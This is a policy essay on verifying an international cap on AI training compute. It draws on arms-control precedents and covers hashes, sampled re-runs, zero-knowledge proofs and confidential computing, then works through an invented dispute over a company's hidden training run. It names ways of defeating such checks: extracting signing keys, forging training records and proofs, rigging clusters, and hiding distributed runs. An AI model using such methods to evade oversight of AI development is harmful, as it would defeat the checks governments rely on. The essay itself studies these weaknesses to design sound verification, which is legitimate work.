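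The United States gave Russia more detail in private than it made public. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department disclosed in 2017 that it had given Russia the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. But it did not publish the missile's designator, 9M729, until late that year. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, complained to TASS that the Americans had long refused even to say which missile they meant. Once they named it, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed and said its range was under 480 kilometres.

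Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge that Russia had violated the INF Treaty in late November 2018, a month after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The treaty let a state test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land, provided it did not intend to base the missile on land. According to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, so either flight could look legal on its own.

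The case therefore depended on showing that both launchers had fired the same type of missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this partly explained why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun". To prove the match, the United States would presumably have had to reveal how it tells similar missiles apart.

Each government accused the other of trying to learn its secrets. Coats said that Russia kept demanding information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Ryabkov said the Americans wanted the time and place of every test of such missiles to pick out "dubious" ones, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists But Denies U.S. Claims*. Both complaints could have been justified. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress, and it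 had no neutral members to examine both sides' records.

In January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. Washington refused, saying an inspection couldn't confirm how far the missile flew, and insisted that Russia destroy it under verification. Ryabkov objected in TASS's *US demands to dig deep into Russia's missile sector inadmissible* that verified destruction would open Russian missile technology to deep analysis by American specialists.

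A week later, Russia showed reporters and foreign officers the missile's launcher and canister. American and NATO officials stayed away. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* pointed out that nobody could tell from outside what was in the canister, and that Russia could call any missile the 9M729.

The United States could have answered one claim made at the briefing. A Russian general said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty's limit. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, argued that Washington should say whether this was false or whether the long flight had taken place elsewhere. An answer would have revealed little, since Russia already had the coordinates, but Podvig doubted that Washington would give one. The State Department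 published a further account on 30 July, three days before the treaty ended, and Ryabkov called it "sheer lies" in Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*.

Physical evidence appeared years later in Ukraine. Sources there gave Reuters photographs of missile fragments, some stamped 9M729, and outside specialists thought the debris was probably genuine. Ukrainian prosecutors said one missile, fired on 5 October 2025, had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters could not verify the photographs' location or date, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. If the prosecutors are right, the missile now in use flies more than twice the treaty's limit. Russia could have modified it since 2019, but the evidence makes the American charge considerably more believable.

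Russia had an easy reply for five years because the United States kept much of its evidence secret. More disclosure would probably not have changed Russia's behaviour, since Russian officials knew what they had built. But other governments and the public needed persuading, and the United States could have reached many of these people through neutral experts without revealing its sources to Russia.

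### Managed access and the chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for protecting an inspected state's secrets. During a challenge inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances or their ingredients are present. It may let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspected violation in another way.

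Inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample only with a list of relevant chemicals. The instruments then report any matches without displaying the plant's other products. An experienced chemist can still see the layout of the site, the size of its workforce and much of its equipment.

Covers would protect less in a data centre, because seeing the rows of servers reveals little. Both the evidence of a violation and the owner's secrets are in the machines' memory and logs. Inspectors would need the equivalent of the restricted instrument, a program that reads the logs and reports only whether they match the declaration.

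The Convention also regulates how information is handled afterwards. The OPCW classifies it at three levels, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a state believes the organisation has leaked its secrets, the director-general investigates. Disputes between a state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people appointed by member states. No state is publicly known to have brought it a case.

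That could mean the rules work, or that states seldom discover leaks. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not recover its loss from the organisation. A five-year limit would suit AI fairly well, since most training methods will be out of date by then, but it would not suit the location of a military data centre.

### Intelligence, trade secrets and closed hearings

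The IAEA has no intelligence service, but it accepts intelligence from governments. In February 1993, its Board looked at American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images persuaded the Board partly because they were consistent with discrepancies the agency had found in its own samples. The Board demanded access, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

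An independent body can also expose bad intelligence. In early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency soon found they were forged, and one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

Keeping evidence secret can leave the accused state unable to answer it. From 2005, the International Atomic Energy Agency questioned Iran about documents from American intelligence that described work related to a nuclear warhead. The agency reported in 2008 that it had received much of this material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents fabrications and complained that it could not examine them. An AI treaty could let governments submit intelligence to help inspectors decide where to look, but require the formal finding to rest on evidence that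 the accused state can see.

Trade panels face a similar problem with company secrets. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the World Trade Organization's panels let only approved people read the most sensitive documents, on isolated computers in secure rooms, and left the confidential figures out of the published rulings. This kept secrets from competitors, but the approved readers still remembered what they had read, and outsiders could not check every step of the reasoning.

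British courts sometimes hear secret evidence in cases about national security. A lawyer with a security clearance reads it for the accused but generally can't discuss the case with him afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that a suspect must still learn enough about the allegations to instruct that lawyer effectively. In an AI treaty dispute, the accused state might need to know at least the building, the dates and the approximate size of the alleged run. Even these details could expose a source if only three people knew the dates.

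Harack points out that people in any of these roles remember what they see, which limits how far the parties can rely on them. The parties can instead use a program, which they can inspect line by line and design to keep only the answer.

### How a hash fixes the evidence

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

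A developer could hash its training logs every hour and send only the hashes to the verifier, which would learn nothing about the logs' contents from them. If a dispute arose months later, the developer would produce the log for the hour in question, and both sides would hash it again. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the developer sent the hash.

Short or predictable files need extra protection. Suppose the United States had sent Russia a hash of the date of one missile test between 2008 and 2014. That period has only 2,557 dates, so Russia could have hashed them all in an instant and found the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents such guessing.

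The accuser can use the same technique. It could file a hash of its evidence on the day it makes the accusation and later show the file to neutral experts, who would know that nobody had changed the evidence to fit the accused state's reply. But a hash can't show that the file was true. A developer could hash a false log on time, and an accuser could hash an invented report. Inspectors therefore need some independent record of what the chips did, such as data from a device on the network cables.

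### Re-running part of the work

To find out whether a log is true, a verifier can repeat some of the work that it describes:

1. During training, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and sends hashes of each saved copy, the code and the data for each segment.
2. After the hashes arrive, the verifier picks segments at random, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones it will have to reproduce.
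3. The developer takes the files for those segments to a small, isolated cluster that both governments guard. The cluster checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster trains the model from the start of each segment and compares the result with the saved copy from the end, within a margin that the parties have agreed.
5. It releases a yes or a no, and both sides watch as staff wipe or destroy the storage.

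Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the cluster. The governments could run the same check on two sets of machines, one from each side, and release the answer only if both sets produced the same one. A machine that had been tampered with might still encode secrets in the timing of its answer, so the governments could release answers at fixed times through equipment that both monitor.

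Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared computing. The inspected state also has to bring its weights and training data into a building where its rival has equipment and guards, which is a considerable risk when the dispute is over a minor anomaly.

Restricting answers to yes or no limits how much a verifier can learn, because each answer carries at most one bit. The verifier could not extract a model with two terabytes of weights this way, since those weights contain 16 trillion bits. But 20 well-chosen questions can single out one number among a million, which would be enough to learn how many chips a military site holds.

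### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben is colour-blind. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

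For an AI model, the developer's computer turns the calculation into a huge set of equations. It then proves that it has numbers that satisfy all of them and match the hashes it sent earlier. The verifier can check the proof quickly and never sees the weights. The files stay in the developer's building, so this method would not need a jointly guarded cluster.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to make. With zkLLM, a system published in 2024, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took about 13 minutes on one chip. The pass itself would normally take well under a second. At that rate, 100 chips could prove about 10,800 randomly chosen passes a day. If all of them were correct, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the day's passes were false. Spot checks on a model that answers queries may therefore be practical, at least for models of that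 size.

Proving training takes far more computation. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger and trains for many thousands of steps. Newer methods will reduce the computation needed, but no public example comes close to proving a full frontier training run. Many systems also hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which a developer may regard as secret.

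### What people have built and broken by 2026

Confidential computing is the most available of the more ambitious tools. The processor encrypts data while working on it, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read the data. It also signs a statement about which program it ran. Nvidia sells the feature in its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Harack reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a related process with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which they inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

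The participants in that demonstration were cooperating. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign their statements, and showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protections too. Chipmakers generally don't promise to defend against someone with physical access. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building, so physical access is the main threat.

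| Tool | State in late 2026 | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of files | In everyday use | They don't show that a file was true when its owner hashed it |
| Confidential computing | On sale, with a demonstration on private data | Researchers extracted signing keys with cheap equipment |
| Re-running sampled training | Small experiments | In 2022, researchers forged the records of one such method for less than the cost of training |
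| Cluster guarded by two rival states | No public example | Nobody has publicly tested one against a hostile state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Practical for spot checks on medium-sized models | In 2022, coding errors in several systems let researchers forge proofs |

Baker and colleagues say that states still have to build jointly secured clusters. Their other open problems include detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. For now, confidential computing might be enough for an ordinary commercial model. Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, and suggests combining hashes with a neutral data centre instead.

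### When a yes or no does not persuade

Suppose the American government thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese training run exceeded the cap, and a 10% chance that China has rigged the jointly guarded cluster to clear every run. The cluster then reports that the run stayed under the cap. If the cluster is otherwise always right, this result lowers the American estimate of a violation to about 9%. If the government thinks the chance of rigging is 50%, its estimate of a violation falls only to 33%. Repeating the check on the same cluster wouldn't lower the estimate further, because a rigged cluster would clear the run again.

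A government in that position will ask for other information, perhaps the size of the run or the logs themselves. Each answer reduces its doubts but also reveals more about the developer. A check that fails for technical reasons could also accidentally show the verifier something about the machines in the cluster.

Negotiators faced the same problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were needed, but inspectors could also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

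Daley argues that AI could worsen the conflict between verification and secrecy, because better analysis helps an inspector infer unrelated secrets as well as detect violations. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and information about hiring and purchases. It could also store the data and analyse them later with a more capable system.

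If each power reading estimates a cluster's efficiency with a random error of 10%, averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the error to 1%. The more precise estimate could help a verifier notice hidden work, but it would also reveal to a competitor how well the developer uses its chips.

Daley argues that the inspected state responds by restricting its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty at home then use that doubt to demand more access, and the other side becomes more afraid of spying. Daley's argument does not rest on measurements. Better analysis could also allow the parties to collect less data. If a new detector works with one reading an hour instead of one a second, they can stop collecting the rest. But the verifier would have to give up data it already receives, which governments rarely do unless a rule requires it.

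Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

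### Widening disclosure in stages

The parties could agree in advance on how to widen disclosure if an answer fails to settle the matter. The stages below are a proposal, ordered by how much each could reveal.

| Stage | What the accused discloses | Who sees it | The most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A yes or no to one written question | Both governments | 1 bit |
| 2 | Which of 16 agreed size bands a run falls into | Both governments | 4 bits |
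| 3 | Pass or fail for each of 100 re-run segments | Both governments | 100 bits |
| 4 | Logs and interviews, in a closed room | Neutral experts, who give both governments a short summary | Whatever the experts remember or leak |
| 5 | Managed access to the hall and the disputed code | Neutral experts, and the accuser's inspectors if the accused agrees | No fixed limit |

To move up a stage, the accuser should have to name the unanswered question and explain why the next disclosure would answer it. Daley wants new demands for access to rest on tested evidence. The parties could meet that standard by planting violations in trial data before the treaty takes effect and recording which tests catch them. If the stage 2 test misses a certain way of disguising a violation and the stage 3 test catches it, suspicion of that disguise would justify moving to stage 3, but suspicion of a trick that nobody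 has made work would not.

The accuser should also disclose more. Before the experts read the accused state's logs at stage 4, they should see the accuser's evidence under the same conditions. In the 9M729 dispute, neutral experts could have compared American tracking data with Russian test records and reported only whether the long and short flights involved the same missile. Russia might well have refused, but other governments would then have seen it reject a procedure that protected its secrets.

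A guilty party could also use the stages to stall. Each stage would need a deadline of hours or days, and the suspect chips could stay paused while the experts worked. An accuser with strong evidence of a large run should be able to begin at stage 3. The accused might claim that everything is secret, so each government should register its sensitive areas before a dispute starts.

Both governments need a running total of what they have disclosed. They could limit it to 200 bits a year for each site through stages 1 to 3, after which only neutral experts would see new information. Counting bits is crude because one bit about a secret weapon can matter more than 100 about a failed experiment, so the parties would also have to reject questions about anything beyond the alleged violation.

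### Accusations as a way to fish for secrets

A government that wanted to see inside a rival's laboratory could make an accusation it did not believe. Inspections have served as cover for spying before. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN Special Commission's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports strengthened Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies. The commission's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and never returned.

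Fines would do little to deter false accusations made to obtain secrets. Under the earlier proposal, compensation for a mistaken three-day pause on 10,000 chips would be about $1.4 million, while a rival's training method might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It would be more effective to make sure the accuser never receives the information, so that it gains nothing from a false accusation. This is the main reason to give the logs to neutral experts and show governments only the experts' answers.

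The experts could leak secrets, or either government could recruit one. They should work in pairs, leave their notes and devices in the building, and accept a ban on jobs with AI developers for a few years. The ban would make it harder to hire people with recent experience, so the retainer might have to be higher.

Requiring the accuser to file its evidence first would also discourage governments from making unsupported accusations to gather information, because a government with nothing to file could not get past the yes-or-no stage. However, a government with a real source inside a secret project might say nothing, for fear that an expert would expose the source. The parties could limit the requirement to accusations that rest on intelligence. An unexplained reading from an agreed meter would be enough by itself, because both sides already know where it came from.

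Under reciprocal access, the accuser opens a comparable site of its own. This would give a government that makes accusations to learn secrets a reason to hesitate, since it might lose secrets too. The same risk could deter honest accusations, and the two governments would argue over which sites were comparable. It seems better to require reciprocal access only from a government whose accusations have repeatedly failed. For example, after three unfounded accusations in a year, it might have to offer matching access before going beyond stage 3.

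The experts will sometimes see things unrelated to the accusation. They should report any other treaty violations but keep the rest to themselves, including evidence of embarrassing or illegal conduct that the treaty doesn't cover. Without that rule, a government could accuse its rival of exceeding the training cap just to find out what the rival's military was doing with its chips.

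## One dispute worked through

In this invented case, two rival states, Astria and Borovia, have agreed to declare any training run before it exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and each meters the other's large data centres. They use the deadlines, expert panel and stages of disclosure proposed above, and both believe that breakout would take about a year. The agreement limits nothing else, so an undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP is a substantive violation, while leaving a smaller job out of the logs is a procedural one.

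One Borovian data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Its meters suggest that the chips ran at 40% of that peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Logged jobs account for 92% of the site's total. The other 8% is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the limit for a single run. But if five such sites have the same gap, the unexplained total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a single hidden run of that size would break the agreement.

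### Whether the figures are realistic

The chips are realistic but no longer new. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Nvidia, lists the peak speed of the company's H100 as 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁵. It lists 2,500 trillion for the newer GB200, so 40,000 of those would match the site's computing power.

Running at 40% of peak is possible but optimistic. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as the healthy range for training, yet a group of large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% during steady running, or 18% including warm-up after restarts, for an AI model trained on Nvidia's B300 chips. At 20%, the five gaps would total about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a single run that accounted for all of them would be legal.

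The 8% gap is the weakest figure, because it equals only 3.2% of the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. Two honest methods of measuring the same job can differ by that much. Pedersen and colleagues compared developers' own figures with counters inside the chips. For jobs on 768 or more chips, the average difference ranged from 0.3% to 4.1% of the full-speed maximum, depending on job size. Part of such a difference can come from padding, the extra operations a chip performs when a calculation does not fit its fixed block sizes.

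A power meter alone could not establish the gap either. Even in their best case, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out computation using 5.9% of capacity. At five sites over 90 days, that would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the limit. They leave the figure for a whole data centre as an open question. Astria should therefore treat the 8% as a reason to ask questions, not as proof.

### From the first alarm to the inspection

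The accounts cover 1 January to 31 March 2029.

| Date | Evidence | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | One site's account leaves 8% unexplained | Astria's monitoring team | It seals copies of the meter records and sends Borovia a question |
| 6 April | Four more sites show the same gap, for a total above the limit | Astria's chief verifier | She combines the five questions and calls a private meeting of the two states' standing expert commission |
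| 8 April | Borovia answers that every job is in the logs and that the conversion from power to operations must be wrong | The commission, by agreement | It orders closer checks at all five sites |
| 9 April | Inspectors arrive | Borovia | It admits them to all five sites, or refuses one |
| 16 April | Results of re-run jobs, new power measurements and network records | The commission | It closes the case or sends it to the panel |

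The second alarm changes the legal position more than it changes the probability of cheating. All five accounts use the same conversion, so one error in it could have produced all five gaps. The matching percentages point to a common cause, which could be a shared mistake or a shared plan. Astria also has to show that the gaps belong to one run, since five separate jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need no declaration. It can't dismiss the possibility of a single run, because Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let groups of as few as 5,000 chips combine for a large run.

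On 6 April, Astria does not ask for a pause, because it has only one kind of evidence and halting 500,000 chips for three days would cost their operators about $72 million. If a hidden run exists, it grows by about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so waiting until 16 April would add about 11% to it. Astria can accept that growth because the breakout time is a year.

### A calibration fault

In this branch, the re-run jobs match the logs but use more power than the conversion predicts. The two states calibrated the conversion on jobs that kept the chips' arithmetic units busy. Since then, Borovia's operators have taken on more work in which the chips mostly wait for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that one should not expect a simple relationship between useful computation and power in such work. If 2.5 × 10²⁵ of the logged operations took twice the energy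 the conversion assumed, the account would show another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations that never took place.

Real accounts contain gaps this large. Pedersen and colleagues found that, for one job on 256 Nvidia chips, the developer's software reported 26% of the chips' peak performance while the hardware counters showed 34%. An inspector comparing the two figures would have found nearly a quarter of the work unexplained.

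On 17 April the commission agrees that the conversion is wrong. Before adopting a new one, the engineers run a known training job, leave it out of a test log, and check that the account shows it as unexplained. With one bad calibration, Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms on permitted queries but flagged only 0.17% of the readings from known training. The engineers' test would catch a fault like that but not the tampered calibration described earlier, because with that calibration the monitor still detected ordinary training.

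By 24 April, the corrected accounts leave less than 1% unexplained at each site, and the case closes with no violation found. Both governments receive the new conversion and a pass or fail for each re-run sample. Astria doesn't see the code or learn whose jobs they were. If the next quarterly accounts are clean, the extra sampling ends in early July. Astria also has to apply the new conversion to its own sites, which might remove or create discrepancies in its accounts.

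Borovia would have reason to leave if Astria announced the suspected violation publicly and then refused to withdraw it, or kept the extra inspectors after the accounts showed no gaps. Astria would be more likely to leave if a new gap appeared every quarter and each one disappeared after another correction in Borovia's favour. To prevent that, neither side should be able to change the conversion without a joint test.

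### A company's secret run

Suppose instead that the re-run jobs use exactly as much power as predicted. The conversion is then sound for those jobs, and the gap needs another explanation. Devices on the network cables show that the five sites exchanged large blocks of data at the same times, although no logged job spans more than one site. This evidence and the power accounts come from separate instruments, so together they meet the standard proposed earlier for a formal finding.

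Astria takes the case to the panel on 17 April. A draw on 18 April selects the three neutral members, who issue an interim order on 20 April. The order requires Borovia to cut the links between the five sites and seal a saved copy of whatever was running across them. Logged jobs inside each site continue, so the order disrupts far less work than a full pause would. By 20 April the hidden run has reached about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

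Borovia's government questions the company that operates the sites and reports on 24 April that the company had been training a model in spare capacity and had concealed this from the authorities. The company objects that the run was legal. Baker and colleagues distinguish the unique operations that a training run requires from those that chips repeat to avoid storing intermediate results, and the power accounts include both. Under an agreement that counted only unique operations, the run would be within the limit if at least a third of its operations were repeats. This agreement counts every operation, and the neutral experts confirm the violation on 27 April. If the agreement had left the counting rule open, the states would have had a second dispute to settle.

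The violation is serious because the company hid it deliberately, but the model itself isn't forbidden, and the company could have kept it if it had declared the run on time. Ordering the company to delete the model would therefore go beyond undoing the violation. On 11 May the two governments agree that the model will stay sealed until Borovia has filed a full declaration and neutral experts have tested the model. The company must also leave 8% of the chips at each site idle until the lost computing equals twice the excess. That takes 73 days, until 23 July, and costs about $140 million. Because Borovia reported the company, it only has to accept closer monitoring until six months pass without a new discrepancy.

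The neutral experts see the logs, the code and the results of the tests. Astria learns the size and dates of the run, the sites involved and a summary of what the model can do, but never receives the weights or the training method. If an employee had helped to reveal the run, only the experts would learn that.

Astria would probably consider leaving the treaty if it found that Borovian officials had known about the run before April, or if the army began using the sealed model. In either case, Borovia would have adopted the company's conduct as its own, and its report of 24 April would look like an attempt to escape a heavier penalty. Borovia might leave if Astria demanded the weights, because a rival could then use any company's offence to obtain that company's technology.

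### A closed military site

In the last branch, Borovia admits inspectors to four sites on 9 April and refuses access to the fifth, which it says houses military systems outside the agreement. Astria records a procedural violation. How much the refusal matters depends on what inspectors find at the other four sites. If a calibration fault explains the gaps there, the unexplained computation at the closed site is at most a quarter of the limit. At the same rate, a run there would not pass 10²⁶ FLOP until 28 December, and a meter on the site's incoming power should show any sharp increase in the rate. Astria could therefore spend months negotiating access.

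In the harder case, the inspectors find that a single unlogged training job ran across the four open sites and ended on 31 March. The unlogged computation at those sites totals 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half a per cent below the limit. Borovia insists that the job was too small to need declaring. If the job also ran at the closed site, the total was about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Borovia broke the agreement.

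The case reaches the panel on 17 April. On 20 April, the neutral members give Borovia two days to choose one of the alternatives to entry listed in the agreement. Borovia chooses a limit on the site's network connection. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising because it would still let the chips answer text queries and probably needs only minor changes to existing technology. Borovia can keep using the hall for its own purposes without anyone having to look inside.

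The limit prevents future participation but doesn't show what happened before April, so the neutral experts examine the other end of the cables, at the four sites Borovia has opened. They find no large transfers to or from the closed site. But someone could have carried data there on drives, and a measurement error of 1% could put the four-site job over 10²⁶ FLOP even without the closed site. On 11 May the panel therefore reports that the evidence is insufficient to show a run above that limit. It does find that Borovia failed to log the job, which is a moderate violation.

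Both governments receive those two conclusions. The experts keep the network records, and nobody outside Borovia learns how many chips the military has in the hall or what it uses them for. The limit on the connection stays, with a review every six months, until Borovia opens the hall or the two states agree on another safeguard. Closer sampling at the other four sites ends after six months without a new discrepancy.

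If Borovia had rejected every alternative by 22 April, its refusal would have become a serious violation, and Astria could have asked the panel for a heavier finding. If the site's power use had then risen sharply while the hall stayed closed, Astria would probably have suspended its own declarations and might have left the treaty. Borovia would probably have stopped cooperating if it had faced a demand for unrestricted entry, or if the experts' notes had leaked to Astria's armed forces.

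### If breakout took three weeks

Suppose a party could gain a decisive advantage three weeks after breaking the agreement. A hidden run across all five sites would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP on 14 March, so the party could have gained that advantage on 4 April, one day after the first alarm.

| Step | Time allowed | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Every 90 days | No; the violator may have its advantage before anyone looks |
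| Question and answer | 5 days | Only if a pause is already in force |
| Closer checks | About a week | Only if a pause is already in force |
| Panel's draw and interim order | 3 days | Yes, if the alarm comes within days of the violation |
| Panel's findings on the facts | 21 days | No, unless the interim order keeps the run stopped |
| Choice of penalty | 14 days | Only as punishment afterwards |

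If each body used all the time it is allowed, the case could last until 25 May, 52 days after the first alarm. Astria would therefore have to get the links between the sites cut on the first alarm, before asking for an explanation. That would be a reasonable precaution for the secret run, but for the calibration fault it would punish five honest sites for an error that both governments had made. Daily accounts would make such errors more common, because an unusual mix of jobs can distort one day much more than a whole quarter.

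Faster detectors would help only partly. The power-rhythm detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated can find training within hours if the meter takes at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it caught only 33% of runs. But Kimpson and colleagues were looking for a run that dominated a data centre's power use, and the hidden run in this case takes up 8% of each site's work.

With so little time, the parties would do better to limit the connections between large sites from the start and require permission to lift the limit. All 500,000 chips working together could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days, while one site alone would need 29 days, even if it did no other work. The limit would also have to cover military sites. Borovia accepted such a limit on its closed hall after a dispute, but it might never have signed an agreement that imposed the same limit on every military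 data centre in advance.
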